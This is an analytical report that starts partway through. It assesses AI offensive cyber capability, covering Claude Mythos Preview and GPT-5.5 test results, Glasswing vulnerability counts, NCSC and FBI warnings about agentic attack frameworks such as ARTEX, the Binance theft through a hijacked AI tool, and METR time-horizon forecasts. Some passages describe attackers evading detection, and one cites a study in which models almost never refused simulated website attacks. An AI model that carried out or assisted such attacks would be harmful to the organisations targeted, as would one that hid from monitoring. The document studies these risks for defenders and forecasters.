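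A gap of one success in ten attempts is almost no evidence that Mythos Preview is better. If the two models were equally good and succeeded five times between them, Mythos Preview would come out ahead about half the time. Epoch AI identified a bigger problem with the comparison. AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and the version Anthropic gave its partners was stronger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. By then AISI was reporting GPT-5.5's result on "The Last Ones" as 3 of 10, and according to Epoch AI no other model had finished "Cooling Tower".

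Ten attempts are still too few for a firm ranking. If the models were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Mythos Preview's six successes to GPT-5.5's three, in Mythos Preview's favour, about 18% of the time. The capture-the-flag tasks were not much help either, because both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI's index is a better guide. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months, and Mythos Preview seven months ahead. Those central estimates are about four months of ordinary progress apart, but the intervals overlap. Anthropic probably overestimated its lead, but that does not mean it exaggerated what its model could do.

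The public release also doesn't show that OpenAI took the danger lightly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. OpenAI gave versions with fewer restrictions only to vetted defenders, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Neither company offered the public a model without safeguards. They disagreed mainly about whether safeguards were good enough to make a public release safe.

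Whether OpenAI was right depends on how well its safeguards hold against determined misuse, which AISI's ability tests did not measure. TechInformed's *Anthropic’s Mythos rollout turns patch speed into a board test* gives some reason for concern about the industry in general. It describes a May 2026 study of eight leading models in simulated attacks on websites, in which six almost never refused. The lack of a catastrophe after a release with safeguards is weak evidence about what a model without them would do.

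Anthropic soon moved towards OpenAI's approach. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, with classifiers that pass some hacking requests to a weaker model. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus took this as proof of a "scare, hype, release" routine. He noted that several people now at Anthropic had worked on GPT-2, which OpenAI at first called too dangerous to release in 2019. But Anthropic had said in April that it planned to release models of this class once it had safeguards, so the release fits either that plan or a search for publicity. The speed of the release is stronger evidence for Marcus's view, because two months is a short time to develop reliable safeguards for a class of model that had supposedly justified an emergency programme.

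The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had suggested that Anthropic restricted the model's release for another reason, a lack of computing power. That may be partly true, since the company was limiting its customers' use at busy times. A lack of computing power would explain the restriction but would not show how capable the model was.

### Attacks on defended networks

Real defenders can interrupt an attack partway through, so a higher score on AISI's simulated network does not translate directly into a higher chance of a successful attack. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model completes all 32 steps in 30% of attempts when nobody is monitoring the network. If each step carried an independent 3% chance of detection, and detection ended the attack, the success rate would fall to about 11%. With a 10% chance at each step, it would fall to about 1%. The success rate therefore depends heavily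 on the chance of detection, which the test did not measure.

They also leave out ways an attacker could adapt. A model might learn to avoid detection, and someone who can run it cheaply against thousands of organisations needs only a few to be careless. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks, so AISI's test may be fairly realistic for them. But the test starts after the attacker has got in. Lindner pointed out that hackers often get in by impersonating a colleague or an IT worker, and that they already had adequate tools for this.

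The evidence on well-defended targets is thin and mixed. Mythos Preview could not exploit the Linux kernel remotely, but it got past V8's sandbox in more than half of the ExploitBench cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that the company's next models could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. Besides software barriers, a defence can include a security team that notices an attack and responds, and none of these results shows how a model fares against one. AISI therefore plans tests with monitoring and live responses.

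AISI is more confident about the direction of change. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by how long an expert would take. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted. AISI cannot say how much better, because both models almost always succeeded on its longest tasks. It also does not yet know whether they mark a new trend. This progress gives even sceptics who think the current tests are too easy a reason to expect models to pass harder ones.

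### What restricting one model can achieve

Commentators did not expect Anthropic's lead to last. Lindner predicted a Chinese equivalent within five or six months and an open one within a year or two. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that they expected models this capable to be widely available in 6 to 12 months. Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here* made a modest case for the restriction, saying that Glasswing provides extra time, but not indefinitely.

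The value of that time depends on how quickly an organisation can repair its systems. Schneier and Raghavan distinguish software that developers can fix and update quickly, such as phones, browsers and major internet services, from equipment that owners rarely update or cannot easily change, such as industrial machinery and many connected appliances. A head start of a few months is valuable to a browser maker. After his team had fixed 271 flaws, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that defenders finally had a chance to win "decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A head start does little for a factory controller that will never receive an update and needs a firewall around it instead.

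Publishing a fix can add to the danger for organisations that are slow to install it, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One complicated exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. As similar models spread, organisations will have less time to install a published fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. This supports Blank's argument in *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) that hardening the largest companies' products "does not trickle down" to the many smaller systems that will go without updates for years.

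Schneier and Lie expected the model to perform best on widely used software, which resembles its training data, and worst on specialised systems such as medical devices. An attacker who understood those systems could supply the missing knowledge, so Schneier and Lie wanted Anthropic to give access to defenders with the same expertise. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. Wider access brings in more of that expertise but also makes a leak more likely. The White House had reportedly urged Anthropic in April not to broaden access.

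Restricting the model is still useful even though other developers will catch up, because attackers cannot exploit flaws that companies fix before then. But one company cannot decide how long defenders have, since their head start ends the day a competitor releases a similar model with weak safeguards. University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* reports that in early May the US administration discussed a mandatory pre-release check for every developer, modelled on the approval of new medicines. Such a rule could prevent a careless release by an American company, but it would not bind developers abroad.

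## What attack and vulnerability figures showed afterwards

In the eight months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, researchers published software flaws at about twice the previous year's rate. British and American agencies reported that attackers were using AI to break into organisations. The view that AI hacking ability matters only in tests is no longer plausible. But the figures don't show how much harm AI has added, and people on both sides cite them.

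### Twice as many known flaws

Most published software flaws receive a standard identifier called a CVE. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, exceeding its total for any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

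Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people searching with AI. In April, Bruce Schneier had called Mythos Preview a real but incremental step. He responded to the surge by writing in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026) that "it is a new world out there". James Wilson of the podcast Risky Business objected in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (2026) that some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, so defenders can learn little about their risk from the number fixed in an update.

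Both reactions are reasonable. The surge is large, but finding old flaws does not make software weaker, and some of the growth is administrative. Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks exploitation, points out that more organisations are now authorised to issue CVEs.

### How many flaws attackers used

VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 1.4% of flaws, a share it described as stable. Because the total number of flaws doubled, a stable share means twice as many were exploited. VulnCheck listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026. If the share was also 1.4% in 2025, that year's figure would have been about 670.

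Other counts rose too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers flaws that became public and came under attack in the same period, and Greig's *Google* (2026) reports the totals. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New CVEs | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November |
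| Flaws disclosed and exploited (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August |
| Additions to the US government's list | 224 | 324 by 27 November |
| Median time from publication to exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days | 80 days in the first half |

Google's figures average about 11 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026, an increase of two-thirds. None of these sources counts attacks, and attackers might use one flaw against a single company or thousands.

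The 2026 share may still rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws published in the autumn. The surge itself may partly explain the shorter median, because when more flaws are new, more of the ones attackers choose will be new too.

Google found that attackers were mostly exploiting flaws that developers had already disclosed and fixed, rather than new zero-days. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare old and new versions of a program than to search for unknown flaws. Anthropic had shown in April that Mythos Preview could turn known Linux flaws into working exploits. But the number of exploited flaws does not show which tools the attackers used.

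### Glasswing's repairs

Project Glasswing was supposed to give defenders time to fix their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers a review by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

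The success rate depends on which total one uses:

| Flaws fixed | Total | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | 37,966 possible flaws found by the model | 0.6% |
| 217 | 5,083 fixed or reported to maintainers | 4.3% |
| 629 | 5,087 in Anthropic's late-November account | 12.4% |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity used the first total, 37,966, and called the result "a staggering failure". But most of these were unchecked candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. The higher number of fixes comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The ledger may have been out of date, since Garrity had found 442 CVEs credited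 to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marked as fixed.

The ledger also leaves out much of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate Glasswing's overall repair rate.

Garrity's criticism of the open-source work is stronger. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes. It had also begun offering a scanning service that left maintainers to check the results. Mythos Preview had earlier found one minor flaw in curl, the data-transfer software. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. The 94.2% figure covers only findings that outside reviewers had examined, so it is weak evidence of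 how accurate unreviewed reports are.

Slow repairs support more than one conclusion. They fit David Lindner's argument in April that organisations already knew of more flaws than they fixed. They also support Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, because an attacker with the same tool might find thousands of flaws that nobody had repaired. The more than 1,650 duplicates in the ledger show that Mythos Preview was often not the only way to find a flaw, but also that others may soon find a flaw that is kept secret.

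Garrity thought the danger had been exaggerated because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. At the general rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) had reported a similar pattern in July, when a VulnCheck researcher said AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack. The low exploitation is good evidence that disclosing these flaws did not cause a wave of attacks, but exploitation would also be low if Glasswing worked.

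### What the agencies reported

In late September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation when it published its annual review on 3 November.

Three weeks later, the NCSC's assessment had changed. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Kris B, Ellen T and David Chismon of the NCSC described attackers' use of "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made software that lets an AI model carry out much of an attack. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security testing. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC found a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September.

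This does not necessarily contradict the annual review. Attackers who switch from older tools to AI increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without adding to the total. Victims may also take weeks to discover and report a break-in.

People who had predicted harm could cite the marked rise, greater speed and lower cost reported in the November statement. Those who had predicted continuity could cite the same statement's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

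Experts disagree partly about whether old methods used on a larger scale count as a new danger. Suppose an attacker can try 100 organisations a month by hand, and 2% of them have left a known flaw unfixed. The attacker gets into two. If a tool lets the same person try 1,000, they get into 20 without any new technique. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described the risk in these terms, whereas in April Anthropic had instead emphasised the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws.

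The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) said that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns worldwide since at least October, including against government and law enforcement. The FBI now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, so the phrase is not a claim about how capable the tools are.

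The warning focuses on ARTEX, a free framework released in July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI gave no count of incidents. ARTEX disappeared from the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but a search of web data up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the framework disappeared. Some belonged to researchers and authorised testers, but removing the original had not stopped the tool from spreading.

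Between these two warnings, the NCSC also described an advance in the best models, two of which had solved the hardest simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". A week earlier, the NCSC had said that attackers' AI tools provided no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Both statements can be true, because the first is about the strongest models in a test and the second is about the tools criminals were using.

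### The Binance theft

Even a well-investigated attack can be hard to classify. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft shows that companies create a new weakness when they install AI tools that an intruder can take over. It would be poor evidence that AI gives attackers skills they lack, though a count of "attacks involving AI" could still include it.

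### The limits of the counts

Agencies can count only the attacks someone notices and links to AI. The NCSC described the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, but warned that later ones might not be. One of the FBI's clues to ARTEX is the word "artex" in the label a program sends when it contacts a website, and an attacker can change that label. Reported cases may therefore rise partly because detection improves, or fall because attackers learn to hide.

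The attacks are also a poor test of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards. The NCSC attributed the low cost of attacks to the frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to AI models. This fits Gary Marcus's argument in April that openly available models could already do a fair amount of the same work. A supporter of the restriction could reply that if weaker models already cause trouble, a stronger one would have caused more.

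Attackers and defenders were both using AI, so a change in the number of attacks combines two opposite effects. Suppose successful attacks rise from 100 a month to 130, and nothing changes except the use of AI. Attackers' tools could have added 30 attacks while AI-assisted repairs prevented none, or added 70 while repairs prevented 40. The total can't distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same months without the tools. Comparing software that Glasswing searched with similar software that it did not search would be more informative, although Anthropic chose its partners because their software was unusually important.

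### Which predictions can be scored

Few of the predictions made before these events gave both a quantity and a date. FIRST, an international association of security teams, made one that did, forecasting 66,000 CVEs (publicly catalogued security flaws) for 2026. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that the total passed that number in September, and by mid-November VulnCheck's count was about 50% higher than the forecast. FIRST clearly underestimated the surge, but it was forecasting how many flaws would be published, not how much harm they would cause.

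Anthropic's researchers predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or by May 2027 at the latest. Lindner had expected a Chinese equivalent by about October. Judging whether either prediction came true requires agreement on what counts as equivalent. One possible standard is an openly downloadable model that matches Mythos Preview's 21 full exploits on ExploitBench.

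Official warnings were mostly vaguer. In the spring, the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates and a greater risk of widespread exploitation (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). The updates came, but a warning of greater risk is hard to prove wrong. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said that AI would transform hacking within months, but did not say what would count as a transformation. In September, Chismon correctly predicted that AI-enabled attacks would grow, but he did not say by how much, and the main evidence that they did comes from his own agency. The sceptics were no more precise. David Sacks had said that Anthropic would lose credibility if the threats did not materialise, but gave no deadline.

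In November, Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He could easily have been more exact, because the NCSC already had a baseline of about four nationally significant incidents a week, which it had described as relatively steady in the spring (The Record, 2026, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*). If he had named a weekly figure and a month, anyone could have checked his prediction.

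The NCSC's annual review included one forecast with an event, a date and a rough probability. The agency considered it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files or systems and demand payment. To score the forecast, the NCSC would have to define "AI-powered" beforehand. Otherwise, either side could cite an attack like the one on Binance as evidence.

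## METR's time horizon and forecasts of advanced AI

Forecasts of general AI progress are often more precise than forecasts about hacking, and many of them extend the same graph. The graph, made by the non-profit METR, shows the longest tasks that the best AI models can complete, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. This time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026.

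Some forecasters who follow METR's time horizon figures expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a particular kind of program. A task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The calculation has five steps:

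1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR times the successful attempts. If several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
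3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

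Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, because 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was close to this pattern, with a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%.

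In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors published a list of its limitations through METR, beginning with a common misreading. A one-hour time horizon means that a successful attempt replaces an hour of human labour, not that the model works by itself for an hour. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

### From one hour to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249). The pace since 2024 looked faster, but they had only six models from that period.

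METR (2026) then enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the enlarged set, compared with 165 days on the old one. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty, so the choice of tasks probably explained part of the apparent change in pace.

Even this larger set soon became too easy, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated by February. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

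| Published | Longest horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 1 hour | 7 months, since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.3 months, since 2023 |
| November 2026 | up to 27 hours | about 3.6 months |

A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year. A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten.

Comparing figures from different sets of tasks can be misleading. Between the first and last rows of the table, the horizon rose from one hour to 27 hours, which is 4.75 doublings in about 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. But METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, and 27 hours is little more than one doubling beyond that. Someone who compared only those two estimates would conclude that progress had slowed.

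Ajeya Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. The November figure was 27 hours, close to her original prediction, although METR was using different tasks by then.

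A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with far less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of a few minutes in 2023, so this may explain some of the rapid growth over the next two years. It does not explain the growth since early 2025, which all took place above 30 minutes.

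### The case for short timelines

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that relied partly on lengthening time horizons. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029.

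The biggest single influence on Lifland and colleagues' change was METR's report on how far AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, not the time horizon. They published ten days before METR released its 27-hour figure. The time horizon provides a separate, three-part argument for short timelines.

The simplest argument for short timelines is that the trend has lasted. The horizon has grown from a few seconds of human work in 2019 to more than a day, and each new set of harder tasks has soon become too easy. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January update, predicted that growth of ten times a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable fraction of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It still took the pace as a sign of short timelines. METR's latest doubling time also amounts to tenfold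 growth a year, so the predicted slowdown was not yet visible in November.

The second part is that growth should eventually become faster than exponential. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could complete every task that human experts can, however long, at least half the time, its 50% time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never becomes infinite at any particular date, so Kwa and colleagues concluded that if anyone builds such a system, the long-term trend must at some point outpace an exponential. The idea is plausible for human work too. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from a one-minute task to a two-hour task takes planning and the ability to recover from mistakes.

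The third part is that AI can help build better AI. Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that AI would automate a substantial share of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon. The horizon has now reached 27 hours, so if they were right, the trend should speed up about now.

The argument about infinite horizons is sound, but it doesn't establish when the curve will bend. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times form a geometric series and the horizon becomes infinite after 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months. With a 20% reduction it takes 18 months, and with 5% it takes 72. Nobody has enough data to distinguish between these rates. METR's list of limitations includes a similar warning about the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, in which changing the corresponding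 parameter can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### Why short tasks remain unautomated

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI asked why people still write billions of emails, most of which take less than an hour, if models can already do hour-long tasks. It proposed three explanations that sceptics still use.

Time horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. At the time, the best systems completed just over 40% of a set of simple computer tasks, such as using ordinary desktop programs, that took people a median of under two minutes. At the other extreme, a rough calculation based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. METR later measured horizons in other fields and found them similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on vision.

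Another is reliability, because many jobs need a success rate well above 50%. If β is 1, the horizon at 99% success is 1/99 of the horizon at 50%, so a model with a one-hour horizon could do only tasks of about 36 seconds that reliably. Epoch AI treated its own version of this figure cautiously because METR's data are too sparse at such high success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks.

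The last explanation is that real work depends on context. Answering an email about a job offer, for example, requires knowing whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. METR's original tasks came with nearly all the information needed to do them. But real tasks are hard to separate from one another, and much of the knowledge they require comes from earlier conversations that nobody wrote down.

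Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure this problem. They scored their longer tasks on 16 features of "messy" real work, such as unclear goals, scarce resources or a situation that changes during the work. Each extra feature lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks, and argues that this should have been the paper's main result.

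However, success rates on the messier half improved just as quickly. On tasks under an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between early 2023 and 2025. This suggests that AI reaches a given success rate later on messier tasks but improves just as fast, at least for the tasks METR tested. But those tasks had only 3.2 of the 16 messiness features on average, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15, so their result is weak evidence about work of that kind.

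More recent evidence also shows that models do much better on checkable tasks than on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of its November work, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had found that AI progress accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. The same training may help models much less with judgements such as choosing what to research next.

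Epoch AI also tried six models on work that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's work is a small sample of the economy, but much of it is research, which is close to what the AI Futures Project is forecasting.

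Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, went further and argued that horizons in real work are both shorter and growing more slowly. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's graph were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. By his figures, OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

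Part of this gap may come from the tasks. People had completed every one of METR's 2025 tasks at least once, so all of them were possible. But employees sometimes give an agent a job that nobody could do as described. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. If 15% of jobs are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and with β at 1 its 80% horizon becomes a quarter as long. If 19% are impossible, it must succeed at nearly 99% of the others, and the horizon becomes a twentieth as long. A 50% threshold would be much less sensitive to impossible jobs.

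Naam's claim about slow growth matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap. His comparison of OpenAI's internal growth with the forecasts covers only June to October, and staff change which tasks they give AI as they learn what it can do. If they hand over harder work as models improve, the measured horizon can stay short while the models' ability rises. Several more months of data from a fixed set of real tasks would be much stronger evidence.

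### Witkin's critique of the human timings

Witkin mainly criticizes the graph's vertical axis, which depends on how long people took to complete the tasks. He estimates that METR had only about three successful timings for each of most of the longer tasks. METR recruited many of the people through its employees' professional contacts, and several of them did more than one task. They were often unfamiliar with the kind of problem they were given. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, and Witkin argues that an hourly wage rewards people for working slowly.

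METR did offer bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus. Epoch AI thought the pay scheme instead encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so that they could move on to more profitable tasks. METR's timings include only successful attempts, so if people making slow progress gave up, the recorded times would be too short. So it is unclear whether the pay made the timings too long or too short overall.

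His best evidence that they were too long comes from METR itself. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on a handful of real problems in METR's own software as the people who maintain it. If a model's horizon is five hours by the contractors' standard, it might be less than an hour by the maintainers'.

The right standard depends on what the forecast is about. The models succeeded on these problems about as often as their horizons predicted from the contractors' times, but less often than predicted from the maintainers' times. A time horizon is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much work a model can take over from a skilled newcomer, but it greatly overstates how much the model can take over from someone who has worked on the same software for years.

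METR and many of its readers reply that such errors hardly matter for the trend. If every estimate of how long a task takes humans is ten times too long, every model's horizon is too, and correcting the error moves the whole line down without changing its slope or the doubling time.

Witkin answers that the error is not the same for every task. Specialists might finish a long task much faster than METR's contractors did, but nobody can save much time on a task that takes a few seconds. Correcting the times would then lower the recent horizons more than the early ones and make the slope shallower. He also found that about a third of the task families he could identify had public solutions, which models might have memorised during training. Memorisation would raise the models' scores on some tasks and not on others.

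The logic of his answer is correct, and an uneven error would have to be very large to change the trend much over the full period. If GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 59 minutes in 2025, the horizon doubled 10.8 times. If the two-second figure is right but the 59-minute one is ten times too long, it doubled 7.5 times, and the doubling time rises from about seven months to about ten, which is still very fast.

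The evidence for the recent acceleration is more sensitive to measurement error because it covers a shorter range. If the one-hour horizon of March 2025 is right but the 27-hour one is three times too long, the horizon doubled 3.2 times in 20 months, or once every 6.3 months, which is close to the original rate. Such an error is conceivable because people time long tasks least often. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. METR acknowledges in its list of limitations that a systematic error in the longer times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

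Correcting some uneven errors would make the trend steeper. METR watched recordings of its contractors and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit answers. Witkin cites this as proof that the times are inflated. A fixed delay of a few minutes inflates the time for a ten-minute task proportionally far more than for a ten-hour one, so removing it would shorten the early horizons most.

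Witkin also objected that METR's confidence intervals treated the human times as exact. The online analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) has since repeated the calculation with uncertain times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis counted people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

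ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a typical engineer would need, and the true trend is steeper than METR's. Witkin suggested the reverse, and better data on who did which task could show which is closer to the truth.

Witkin is right that METR's figures are a poor guide to the length of task that "humans" in general could hand over to AI. He goes too far in concluding that the graph is useless, because the rapid growth since 2019 remains after every correction anyone has calculated. A commenter on his article suggested that he predict how long a different group of engineers would take on the same tasks, so that METR or another group could check.

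### From 27 hours to a month of work

Forecasters often ask when the horizon will reach 167 hours, about the number of hours a person works in a month. Kwa and colleagues chose this target partly because new employees typically begin to be useful after about a month. The time needed to reach it on an exponential trend is:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

The horizon must grow 6.2-fold to go from 27 hours to 167 hours, which takes 2.6 doublings. That is about 9 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or about 18 months if each takes seven.

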